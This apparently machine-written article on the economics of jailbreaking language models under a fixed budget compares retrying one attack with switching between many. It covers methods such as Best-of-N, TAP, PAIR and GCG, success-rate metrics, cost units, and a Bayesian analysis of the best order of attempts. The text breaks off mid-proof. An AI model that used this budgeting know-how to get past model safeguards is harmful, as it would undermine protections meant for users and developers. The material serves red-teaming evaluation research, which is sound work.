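# Attacker economics in red teaming: many distinct attacks or repeated attempts under a fixed budget

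## Red teaming under a budget: attempts, attacks and success

Red teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse harmful requests, and a red teamer looks for inputs that still get a harmful answer. *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of the field by Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025), describes red teaming as a controlled process that model developers typically run themselves to find weaknesses and decide how to fix them. People who want to misuse a model do much the same work without permission.

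A red teamer has a limited number of model calls or a limited amount of tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill), money or time. After each refusal, the attacker has to choose between sending the same attack again and trying a different one. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) discuss this choice as "attacker economics" in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*. They begin by noting that when the number of trials is fixed, every repeat of an old attack takes the place of a new one. Repeating an attack can help only if the model's answers to the same input vary, as they usually do.

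### Targets, requests, attacks and judges

The target is the model under attack together with its safeguards. The definition includes safeguards because the same model can be deployed with different ones. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, whereas organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. They are two separate targets for an attacker, and an attack that fails on Fable may work on Mythos.

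A request is the harmful task that the attacker wants the target to carry out. Benchmark makers, who assemble fixed collections of test requests, call it a behaviour. An attack is a method that turns a request into an input meant to make the target comply. An attempt is one input sent and one response received. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), an attack τ transforms a request P, the target L returns the response R = L(τ(P)), and a judge J scores R as 1 for success or 0 for failure. This definition lets τ leave P as it is, so sending the request unchanged counts as the simplest attack.

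Four types of attack recur in the literature. A fixed template puts every request into the same prepared text. Random alteration makes small random changes to a request and sends each version. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known example, Best-of-N, which tries up to N altered versions and keeps any that succeed. In rewriting by an attacker model, a second language model rephrases the request, usually based on the target's last refusal. Gradient-based optimisation uses a model's parameters to calculate which changes to the input make a compliant answer more likely. This requires full ("white-box") access to the model, so an attacker who can reach the target only through its public interface ("black-box" access) has to run the calculation on another model and hope that the result also works on the target. The share of the budget that one attempt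 uses varies with the type of attack.

The judge is a person, a model or, in simple set-ups, a list of refusal phrases, and the choice can greatly affect the measured success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks against three small open models, with 50 requests for each. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when success meant the absence of stock refusal phrases, but in 4 of 150 (2.7%) when a language model, Qwen3-30B, graded whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers read the final responses from one of the three target models and found that 31 of 50 had only translated the request back into English.

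### Why the same input gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. At temperature T, a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose there are only two possible first tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer, and the refusal token scores 4 points higher. At T = 1 the model begins to answer about 1.8% of the time; at T = 0.5, about once in 3,000. At T = 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so one unlikely draw near the start can lead to a completely different response.

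Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures and with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random generator) at each. A judge sorted the responses into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests changed category at least once over the 20 runs. The share was 12 to 24% across the five seeds at temperature 1, and still 5 to 12% at temperature 0. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature 0 to small differences in the arithmetic of graphics processors and to errors by the judge.

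These figures overstate what an attacker gains, since a move from refusal to a hedged partial answer counts as a change. They also vary widely by type of request. Of the requests for copyrighted text, 89% were unstable by Larsen's criterion (fewer than 16 of 20 runs agreeing), while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Asking again is therefore much more likely to help an attacker with some requests than with others, at least within 20 runs.

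*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examines the same instability in refusals. The experimenters took prompts that a model refuses under greedy decoding, drew ten outputs for each, and measured the share of prompts with at least one coherent output that was not a refusal. Under ordinary sampling, that share grew with the temperature. Successes are also unstable. When Hughes and colleagues re-sent inputs that had already succeeded under Best-of-N, the target gave a harmful response only about 20% of the time.

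An attacker can succeed through this variation alone. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, 50 harmful requests without changing their wording. None succeeded on a single attempt. They then sampled 100 responses to each request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a common program for running open models. Qwen3-30B classified at least one response as a success for half of the requests, while an informal manual review put the figure at 42%.

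### Attack success rate, and how many attempts it allows

Researchers sum up such results in the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests on which an attack succeeds. The name misleads a little, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, because it suggests a share of attacks. What goes into the fraction is requests, and a request that gave way once in fifty attempts counts for as much as one that gave way every time. An ASR therefore means little until one knows how many attempts the attacker had. The notation ASR@K supplies the number:

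ASR@K = (requests with at least one success in up to K attempts) ÷ (all requests)

If a single attack has an independent 1% chance of success on every attempt, the chance that it fails K times in a row is 0.99^K, so the expected ASR@K is 1 − 0.99^K. This rises from 1% at K = 1 to about 60% at K = 90 and about 98% at K = 392, even though the attack itself has not improved.

The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison. An earlier team tested a method that samples 8 responses to each request under each of 49 settings of the target, or 392 responses in all, and reported an ASR of 89% on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The team reported 31% for a rival gradient-based attack, which got only one response per request, and concluded that its own method was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues object that the first number is an ASR@392 and the second an ASR@1, so the gap could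 come from the extra attempts alone. The two figures therefore don't show which attack was more effective.

Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks on the model Vicuna-7B. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had a 64% success rate with up to 25 responses per request, compared with 32% for a fixed template with one response. When both had at most five responses per request, the template reached 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. Part of that drop may be because the researchers also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one.

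The tidy curve of the 1% example rests on an assumption that real targets break, namely that all requests are equally hard. If 1% of requests always gave way and the other 99% never did, ASR@1 would again be 1%, and so would ASR@392. Measured cases lie in between. Early in 2026 VentureBeat reported figures that Anthropic had published for its model Claude Opus 4.6 under prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in the material a model works on. In a setting where the model operated a graphical interface, without added safeguards, a single attempt got through 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%. With a uniform 17.8% chance the formula would pass 78.6% at the eighth attempt. The likeliest reading is that some cases gave way quickly and others hardly at all. (With safeguards the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%, and in a constrained coding environment it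 was zero.)

Temperature affects ASR@K through this same unevenness. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings on two sizes of Llama 2. ASR@1 stayed near 20% in almost all settings, while ASR@49 rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but more of them went from practically no chance of success to a small one, which adds up over 49 attempts.

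Notation varies between papers. *Top-1* can mean success on at least one of many attempts. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) uses "ASR@4" to refer to a harm score of at least 4 out of 5 and states the number of attempts separately.

### Breadth and depth

An attacker with a fixed budget of attempts can raise the chance of success on a request by increasing breadth, the number of distinct attacks tried, or depth, the number of attempts per attack. If every attack gets the same depth, breadth times depth equals the budget.

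Suppose an attacker has a budget of 20 attempts on one request. Trying 20 attacks once each gives every attack in the collection a chance, but it often discards good attacks after a single failure. An attack that works on a tenth of attempts has a 90% chance of failing its only attempt. Sending one attack 20 times comes close to the most that attack can achieve, but it wastes the whole budget if the target blocks it every time. Trying four attacks five times each is a compromise that gives some protection against both a bad choice and bad luck. The best division depends on how the chances of success are distributed across the available attacks.

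Freenor and colleagues measured how success rates vary between attacks, counting every distinct text as a separate attack. They had GPT-4o write 384 texts and sent each one, word for word, 50 times to a target built on the same model, for a total of 19,200 attempts. Success rates clustered near zero, but a second group of texts succeeded more often. An attacker who doesn't know which texts are which will mostly pick ones that rarely work, which favors trying many different texts at first. Once the attacker finds a text from the higher group, repeating it looks much better. The experiment used one generator, one target and a model from 2024, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

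The attacker also doesn't have to decide in advance how to divide the budget. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) treats the problem as choosing which attack to run next from a fixed library, given a limited number of attempts, when both running an attack and choosing one use resources.

What counts as a distinct attack is partly a matter of convention. Here, best-of-N with N = 20 counts as one attack at a depth of 20, even though its inputs may all differ. A long list of inputs may also contain fewer distinct attacks than it seems to. Lin and colleagues note that automated searches for attacks scale well but often lack diversity.

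### What the attacker wants

The best division of a budget also depends on what the successes are for.

Someone who wants to misuse a model often needs only one success on one request. So does a red teamer who only has to show that a failure is possible, which Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof". Both can stop at the first success and don't need variety for its own sake. If they know of an attack that sometimes works, it makes sense to repeat it. Freenor and colleagues similarly write that when the goal is to exploit a specific vulnerability, repeated trials of a set of attacks may be preferable to a single trial of each attack in a larger set. An attacker who doesn't know of an attack that sometimes works still has to search for one.

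Researchers who compare attacks or rank models want successes on many requests, because ASR counts the requests on which an attack succeeds. Someone planning large-scale misuse wants the same. For both, a second success on the same request adds nothing, so the remaining attempts should go to requests where the attack has not yet succeeded. An attack with a modest chance on every request can therefore beat one that always works on a few. More attempts per request may add little once the attack has succeeded on most requests. In *ContextualJailbreak*, where the attacker varied the input between attempts, the attack succeeded against the open model Llama 3.1 70B on 96% of 50 requests within ten attempts each, and doubling the budget to twenty added very little.

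Developers mostly want a list of distinct weaknesses to repair. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes how Microsoft works with universities, independent researchers and regional experts for this purpose through the External Red Team Alliance. A tenth success with the same template adds almost nothing to such a list, even if it raises the ASR, and a high ASR may come from a single flaw. Developers therefore have the strongest reason to prefer breadth. They still need some depth, because one refusal does not show that a weakness is absent, and after a repair they have to repeat the old attack many times to check that it no longer works.

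One exercise can serve more than one of these aims. Gray Swan is offering $300,000 in prize money for jailbreaks, tactics that get past the safeguards of models from leading AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). An entrant presumably cares most about winning, and may well do best by working on one promising idea until it is exhausted. The companies whose models are attacked gain more if entrants try different ideas.

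## What an attempt costs

Attempts differ in price, but dividing a budget between breadth and depth assumes that they all cost the same. An attack that makes fewer calls to the target can still cost more. In *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*, Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers (2026) tested 18 requests on the open model Llama 3.1 8B with two automated attacks, GPTFuzzer and PAPILLON, which both use a helper model to write templates. GPTFuzzer made 9,000 calls to the target and PAPILLON made 6,600, but outside models cost $0.47 for GPTFuzzer and $2.70 for PAPILLON. GPTFuzzer succeeded on 15 requests and PAPILLON on 4, so the outside models cost about 3 cents per successful request with GPTFuzzer and 68 cents with PAPILLON.

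Martignago and colleagues attribute the gap to template reuse. GPTFuzzer writes one template at a time and tries it on all 18 requests, while PAPILLON writes a new one for each request. The bills omit the labour of the people who had already written the 25 templates GPTFuzzer starts from. Calls to the target were free because it ran on the researchers' own server. If each call had cost more than roughly a tenth of a cent, PAPILLON's total bill would have been smaller than GPTFuzzer's, but its cost per success would still have been higher.

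### Units for counting a budget

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Target calls | Responses from the target | Length of the text, and all work done away from the target |
| Attacker-model calls | Texts that a helper model writes | The target's work, the helper's size, templates that people write |
| Tokens | Text that the models read and write | The size and price of the model handling each token |
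| Floating-point operations (FLOPs) | Arithmetic that the models perform | Limits on access, human work, providers' prices |
| Money | Bills for models and hardware | Unpaid labour, equipment the attacker already owns |
| Working hours | People's time | Machine use, differences in skill |

Token counts are more informative than call counts when inputs differ in length. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) sets a budget in tokens, so longer inputs allow fewer attempts. A budget of 100,000 tokens would allow 100 attempts of 1,000 tokens or ten of 10,000. But a token count doesn't account for model size. Processing L tokens with a model of N parameters takes about 2NL floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications that a computer performs. For 1,000 tokens, that is 16 trillion FLOPs with 8 billion parameters and 140 trillion with 70 billion. Counting FLOPs also captures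 savings that counting calls misses. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) points out that generating another response to the same input can take less computation than responding to a new input, because the model has already processed the first one.

A test can run out of money before it reaches any other limit. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models with a collection of 7,826 requests, but dropped one planned attack on Fable 5.1 because of its cost after the credits ran out.

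Franco's results also show that a single "attempt" can involve very different numbers of model calls. One attack was a tree search, in which an attacker model develops several rewrites in parallel and drops the weak ones. Franco counts each whole search as one attempt, the same as a single persuasive rewrite sent with no feedback from the target. Against Fable 5.1, the search succeeded on 8.75% of requests and the single rewrite on 7.63%, so someone paying by the call would get nearly the same success rate from a far cheaper attack. The search had a much larger advantage against the earlier Fable 5, with 5.02% against 0.42%. Franco used a newer attacker model on Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the difference between the two targets.

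Working hours matter most for attacks that people write by hand. A program's running time is a poor substitute for working hours because it depends on the hardware, and nobody has to be present while the program runs.

### Equal budgets of target calls

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures every attack's budget in calls to the target model. It compares 11 black-box attacks on five models: two sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, and GPT-4o. Each attack could make up to 100 calls per request and stopped at its first success. Every response from the target counted as a call, including refusals, blocked responses and responses to warm-up queries, so a batch of ten responses counted as ten calls. The paper counts calls to attacker models separately.

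The team reports two main measures. ASR@B is ASR@K counted in target calls, with the same limit for every attack. The average number of target calls (ATC) shows how quickly the successes come:

ATC = (target calls used on all requests) ÷ (number of requests)

A request that gives way on the seventh call adds 7 to the total, and one that never gives way adds the full B.

As in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, changing the budget reversed the ranking of two attacks. In a test of 200 requests on Llama 3.1 8B, a tree-search attack called TAP succeeded on 60.5% within 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%, though TAP's ATC was still lower, at 16.2 against 27.4. TAP's failures account for 8.5 of those 16.2 calls, so its successful requests took about 8 calls on average, compared with about 24 for Best-of-N. TAP gets most of its successes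 early, while Best-of-N's random changes keep producing new ones. An attacker limited to five calls would therefore pick the weaker attack by relying on the success rates at 100.

He and colleagues found similar shifts with a second set of 100 requests. The table gives the average ASR (%) over the five targets for four of the attacks. PAIR has an attacker model revise one prompt repeatedly, and ReNeLLM rewrites the request and embeds it in a prepared scenario.

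| Target calls per request | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4 | 16.4 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 83.8 | 36.4 | 27.2 | 29.8 |
| 10 | 92.4 | 45.2 | 38.4 | 36.8 |
| 30 | 97.8 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 43.0 |
| 100 | 99.4 | 71.6 | 78.6 | 54.4 |

Among the eight attacks that the team ranked this way, PAIR came last at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. The averages hide differences between targets. On GPT-4o, with the larger set of requests, Best-of-N never caught up with TAP, reaching 54.5% after 100 calls against TAP's 85.0%. For two of the targets, He and colleagues also redrew the set of requests at random 2,000 times. The curves kept their general shape, but some attacks' ranges overlapped, so a lead of a few points at a single budget is weak evidence that one attack is better.

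The targets in these experiments ran at temperature 0, where resending an identical input would rarely change the answer. Depth therefore means further calls with altered inputs, and the curves measure the value of those calls. An attack made up of eight fixed templates runs out of new inputs after the eighth call.

Most of the five targets date from 2024, and results differ on newer models. He et al. tested some of the same attacks on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a limit of 20 calls per request. On average, ReNeLLM succeeded on 35.3% of requests, TAP on 35.0% and Best-of-N on 7.0%. At 15 calls, TAP was slightly ahead of ReNeLLM. A set of eight fixed templates that had averaged 91% success on the five earlier targets reached 33% on GPT-5 and 11% on each of the other two. Part of the fall may come from stricter marking, because the tests on newer models used a different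 judge that accepted only responses with the top harm rating. It is also unknown whether Best-of-N would have caught up with more than 20 calls.

For an attack that often fails, ATC depends heavily on the budget the researchers chose, because each failure counts as B calls. The recorded numbers don't always follow this rule. One appendix result gives TAP an ASR of 71% on GPT-4o and an ATC of 18.1, although the 29% of failures alone should add 29 calls to the average. An average also gives little information about the slowest cases. *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, by the red-teaming software maker Promptfoo, recommends reporting the median and 95th percentile of attempts to success, together with the tokens or cost per success.

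### Work done away from the target

ReNeLLM leads at every budget in the table, and with the larger set of requests it needed only 3.9 target calls on average. It achieves this by doing most of its work before it contacts the target. An attacker model rewrites the request, and a filter model checks whether the new text still asks for something harmful. If it doesn't, the attacker model tries again, up to a limit of ten attempts. The target receives an input only after this process, so discarded rewrites use many attacker calls but no target calls.

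On Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed a budget of one target call to succeed on 60% of requests, and averaged 17.5 attacker calls. PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls but averaged only 7.1 attacker calls. Many requests used fewer than 13 target calls. PAIR makes about one attacker call for each target call, so it probably used seven or eight target calls on average. If so, PAIR is cheaper when a target call costs less than about 1.5 times as much as an attacker call, and ReNeLLM is cheaper when it costs more. A target call would cost much more than that for someone running a small attacker model against an expensive commercial target, so ReNeLLM would be cheaper.

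He and colleagues don't count calls to the filter model, so ReNeLLM's full total is higher than 17.5. The gap also varies with the set-up. In a test with a different attacker model, a larger Llama target and other requests, ReNeLLM reached a 60% success rate with one target call and 3.83 attacker calls, while PAIR needed a budget of seven target calls and 3.79 attacker calls. On GPT-5, ReNeLLM averaged 26 attacker calls for a 31% success rate, and TAP averaged 45 for 50%. No attack that relies on an attacker model used the fewest target calls and the fewest attacker calls at every success rate.

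### Compute and the work factor

Computer security has long measured the effort of an attack by a system's work factor, which is the computation an adversary needs to break the system, assuming the adversary knows how it works. For a cipher with a 128-bit key, finding the key by trial takes about 2^127 attempts on average, which is far too many to be practical. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluations of language models need a comparable measure, because an ASR doesn't show how much effort each success took. They think developers should aim to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile, since perfect robustness is unattainable.

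They count the total FLOPs used by the target, any attacker model, the judge and any gradient calculations. For each budget of up to ten steps, they compute the risk, which is the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded, and the average FLOPs per request up to that point. Plotting risk against FLOPs gives a risk-compute curve. The "compute to 50% risk" is the average FLOPs per request used by the time the attack has succeeded on half of the requests.

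One of the ten models tested was Tulu3-DPO, an open model with 8 billion parameters, trained on preferences between pairs of answers. With 200 requests, reaching 50% risk took 521 trillion operations for GCG, a gradient-based attack, 80 trillion for PAIR and 41 trillion for randomly chosen templates. GCG uses so much computation because each step runs the target on 128 candidate texts and computes a gradient before asking for one response, all of which would count as a single attempt if only responses were counted.

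Templates reached 50% success with the least compute, but PAIR had the highest success rate after ten steps, at 75% of requests, compared with 67% for templates and 52% for GCG. An attacker who needs to succeed on only half the requests would therefore choose templates, while one who wants as many successes as possible would choose PAIR. The budget can also reverse a ranking of models. Under PAIR, the small model Qwen3-4B resisted better than its safety-trained version, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, when the attacker had used little compute, and worse after that.

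An average over all requests can also hide targets that take little compute to attack. For Qwen3-4B-SafeRL under the template attack, the compute needed to reach 50% risk differed roughly fivefold between categories of harm, with harassment and bullying at the high end and cybercrime at the low end. An attacker who cares only about cybercrime therefore needs less compute than the average suggests.

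Making the target larger increased the compute needed for some attacks much more than for others. Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold for GCG, from 20 to 400 trillion operations, but only 2.8-fold for templates, from 8 to 23 trillion. Part of the difference arises because the total includes the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that uses the same compute whatever the target's size.

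The analogy with ciphers has limits. Ehghaghi and colleagues priced three known attacks and acknowledge that attacks adapted to a particular defence would probably cost less, so their figures are upper limits on what a capable attacker has to spend. Attacks that need a lot of compute also limit sample sizes. When the defence study *Heads of Security* (2026) moved a gradient-based attack to a larger target, it raised the compute budget 50-fold, to 5 × 10^18 FLOPs per attack, which limited it to 20 test cases. The attack succeeded on six cases against one defence and seven against another, too small a difference to rank the defences.

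### Calls or compute?

Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer compute because it puts every attack on one scale. A gradient step, a rewrite by an attacker model and a response from the target are not comparable as "calls", but each can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Unlike running time, the number of FLOPs does not change with faster hardware. They add that FLOPs convert into energy, hours or dollars by a fixed factor, so attacks rank in the same order in any of these units.

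He and colleagues object that nobody outside the company can know how many FLOPs a closed model uses, while anyone can count its responses. They also argue that a single total hides the limits attackers face. Two attacks may use equal compute while one queries the target far more often, and providers restrict queries with quotas, rate limits and abuse detection that can get accounts suspended. The claim about a fixed conversion factor is also weak here, because it assumes the attacker pays the same rate for all computation. Someone who runs an attacker model at home and rents the target by the token pays two different rates.

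Studies that use the same scale don't agree either. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) measured the FLOPs needed to create a successful input and found optimisation much more effective than attacks that use an attacker model. Over ten open models, the best attack, a random search, averaged 89% success, while PAIR, which uses an attacker model, averaged 13%. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) also used FLOPs, but found that prompting attacks tend to be more efficient than optimisation. The two papers tested different attacks, and optimisation methods vary widely in quality. GCG, another optimisation method, averaged only 28% in the 2024 paper. That paper's random search also places the request inside a fixed template,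 and FLOPs don't measure the effort of devising the template.

Counting target calls has the same limitation. He et al. concede that their measure leaves out tokens, prices and the work of developing templates by hand. Which unit is more useful depends mostly on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker who has downloaded an open model can query it without limit and pays only for computation, so FLOPs are close to the real cost. With a closed model behind a provider's interface, the attacker is limited by target calls and money, and attacker calls should be reported alongside them as a separate figure.

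### When success rates can be compared

Matching the budgets removes one obstacle to comparing two attacks. In a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for such a comparison. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the two rates must stand for quantities that make sense to compare. Comparing an ASR@392 with an ASR@1 fails this condition. They suggest that a fairer test would have counted the gradient-based attack as successful if any of 392 of the 500 texts it generated along the way had succeeded.

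The second condition is measurement validity, meaning that each rate has to measure what it is supposed to. Requests that aren't harmful break this condition, because a high ASR on them is weak evidence of how safe the target is. In one benchmark of 160 supposedly forbidden requests, between 31% and 52% succeeded without any attack, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the benchmark's ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly acceptable.

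Judges can break it too, if they make different mistakes on different targets. Suppose an attack truly succeeds with probability α. The judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly accepts a share FPR of the failures. For a single attempt, the expected result is

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose two targets have the same true attack success rate (ASR), α = 50%. If the judge has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first target, the measured ASR is 46%. If those rates are 90% and 30% on the second target, the measured ASR is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both targets, and giving both the same number of calls would not remove the 14-point gap.

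Chouldechova and colleagues recommend comparing any new attack with plain repetition at the same budget. They sent the 160 benchmark requests to Llama 2 7B without changing the wording, drew 50 responses to each at a temperature of 2.0, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. An earlier evaluation of 17 published attacks, with about 50 attempts each, had reported success rates on the same model of 88% for the best attack and less than 60% for most. The judges were not identical, and many of the requests were mild. Even so, much of those attacks' apparent success may have come from the number of attempts.

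## When to retry an attack and when to switch

Repeating an attack can by itself produce a high attack success rate, but switching to a different attack is sometimes a better use of the next attempt. The better choice depends on what the attacker knows about the current attack's chance of success.

Suppose first that the attacker knows the attack's exact probability of success, p. This probability is the same on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. As in the earlier 1% example, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is then 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 10%, this is 65% for ten attempts and 88% for twenty. The second ten add much less than the first ten only because the attacker is less likely to need them. The tenth attempt has the same 10% chance of success as the first, so if this was the best attack available at the start, it is still the best after nine failures.

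### What a failure reveals

Attackers seldom know p. An attack might work well against a given target and request, or hardly at all, and each failure is evidence that it works poorly.

A Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe such uncertainty. It has two parameters, a and b, and gives each possible success rate p a weight proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). Its mean is a/(a+b), which is also the chance that the first attempt succeeds. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so by Bayes' rule the attacker multiplies the weights by 1 − p after a failure. That raises b by one and leaves a alone. After k failures the belief is Beta(a, b+k), and

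P(next attempt succeeds after k failures) = a/(a+b+k)

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this distribution to model how the success rate varies between requests when the attack, target and judge are fixed. Their fitted values often had a below 1 and b below 2. The example a = 0.2 and b = 1.8 falls within that range, but it applies a model of differences between requests to differences between attacks. The uneven success rates that Freenor and colleagues measured across their texts give some support for doing so.

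With these values the average attack succeeds 10% of the time, but few attacks are close to average. About 46% succeed less than 1% of the time, and about 12% succeed more than 30% of the time. An untried attack has an estimated 10% chance of succeeding on its first attempt. That estimate falls to 6.7% after one failure, 2.9% after five, and 0.2/12, or 1.7%, after ten, while a fresh attack from the same collection still has a 10% chance. The estimate falls because an attack that keeps failing is probably one of the many that almost never work.

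To find the chance that a whole run of attempts fails, multiply the chances of failure at each step:

P(n failures in a row) = [b/(a+b)] × [(b+1)/(a+b+1)] × … × [(b+n−1)/(a+b+n−1)]

For a = 0.2 and b = 1.8, the probability that every attempt with one attack fails is 0.741 for five attempts and 0.582 for twenty. An attacker who spends all 20 attempts on one attack therefore succeeds with probability 1 − 0.582, or about 0.42. Trying four attacks five times each raises this to 1 − 0.741^4, or about 0.70, and trying 20 attacks once each raises it to 1 − 0.9^20, or about 0.88.

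Feng and colleagues derive the same contrast for requests. If each of N prompts targets a request drawn at random, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (b/(a+b))^N. If all N prompts target a single request, the chance rises more slowly, following the formula for a run of failures. The same mechanism slows the growth of ASR@K when researchers average over many unequal requests.

The attacker can plan every attempt before starting. The search ends at the first success, so the attacker only ever decides whether to continue after seeing nothing but failures. The order doesn't affect the chance of success within 20 attempts. Cycling through four attacks five times gives the same chance as trying each one five times before moving to the next.

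### Why spreading the attempts wins

The advantage of breadth in this example doesn't depend on the Beta distribution. Write q = 1 − p for the chance that an attempt fails. If the attacker sends one attack n times, all the attempts fail with probability E[q^n], the average of q^n over the possible values of q. If the attacker sends n fresh attacks once each, they all fail with probability (E[q])^n. For n of 2 or more, q^n is a convex function, which means that its graph bends upwards. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average:

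E[q^n] ≥ (E[q])^n

Repeating one attack therefore fails at least as often as spreading the attempts across different attacks, and the two are equal only if the attacker is certain of q. A plan that mixes the two, with n₁ attempts for the first attack, n₂ for the second and so on, fails with probability E[q^n₁] × E[q^n₂] × …. Each factor is at least as large as (E[q])^nᵢ, so no division of the budget fails less often than one attempt per attack.

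How much the attacker loses by repeating an attack depends on how widely the possible success rates vary. In every row of this table, the average success rate is 10% and the budget is 20 attempts.

| What the attacker believes about each attack | Chance on the next attempt after 10 failures | One attack, 20 attempts | Four attacks, 5 attempts each | 20 attacks, 1 attempt each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
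| Succeeds exactly 10% of the time | 10% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Beta(20, 180): close to 10% | 9.5% | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Half never work, half succeed 20% of the time | 1.9% | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Beta(0.2, 1.8): mostly near zero, a few high | 1.7% | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| One in ten always works, the rest never do | 0% | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.88 |

The last column is the same in every row because, with a single attempt per attack, the chance of success depends only on the average success rate. In the third row, the chance of success with one attack can't exceed 50%, no matter how many times the attacker repeats it. Feng and colleagues similarly add to their model a group of requests that fail on every attempt, for example because a filter always blocks them.

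The proof assumes that an attempt costs the same whether the attack is old or new, and that the attacker has a large enough supply of fresh attacks that are as good on average as the old one was expected to be before its first failure. It also assumes that the attacks' success rates are independent, so that a failure with one attack is no evidence about another. If 20 apparently different attacks all had the same unknown success rate because the target handled them in the same way, trying each once would be no better than trying one of them 20 times. In the Beta(0.2, 1.8) example, the chance of success would be 0.42, not 0.88.

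### When a new attack takes work to prepare

Equal prices are the least realistic of these assumptions, since someone has to write, generate or adapt a new attack, while a repeat needs no preparation. Suppose that preparing each attack, including the first, costs as much as four attempts, and that the attacker can spend the equivalent of 20 attempts in all. With the same Beta(0.2, 1.8) belief, the choices are:

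| Attacks prepared | Spent on preparation | Attempts left | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 (6 each) | 0.48 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 (3, 3 and 2) | 0.47 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 (1 each) | 0.34 |

Spreading the budget over as many attacks as possible is now the worst plan, because four-fifths of it goes on preparation. Putting everything into one attack does little better. Two attacks with six attempts each work best, and three attacks are close behind. The example is invented, but the pattern holds more widely. When each attack uses up part of the budget in preparation, the attacker has a reason to try it several times, and the more preparation it takes, the more times the attacker should try it.

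Switching attacks can also take extra effort. In *A Wrinkle on Satisficing Search Problems*, Barnett and Cohen (1983) studied searches in which the effects of one method must be reversed before the next can start. They found an algorithm that gives the order requiring the least effort. Its running time for n methods grows in proportion to n log n, the same as when reversal takes no effort. An attacker faces a mild version of this problem after a failed attempt in a long conversation, if the next attack needs a new conversation with its own opening.

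### Which attack to try first

An attacker with several attacks also has to decide what order to try them in. Suppose attack i succeeds with known probability pᵢ and costs cᵢ, the attacks are independent, and the attacker tries them one at a time until one succeeds. Trying them in descending order of pᵢ/cᵢ minimizes the expected cost.

The proof compares two neighbours in the list, A and B. The attacker pays for the second one only if the first fails, so the expected cost of the pair is

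A first: c_A + (1 − p_A) × c_B

B first: c_B + (1 − p_B) × c_A

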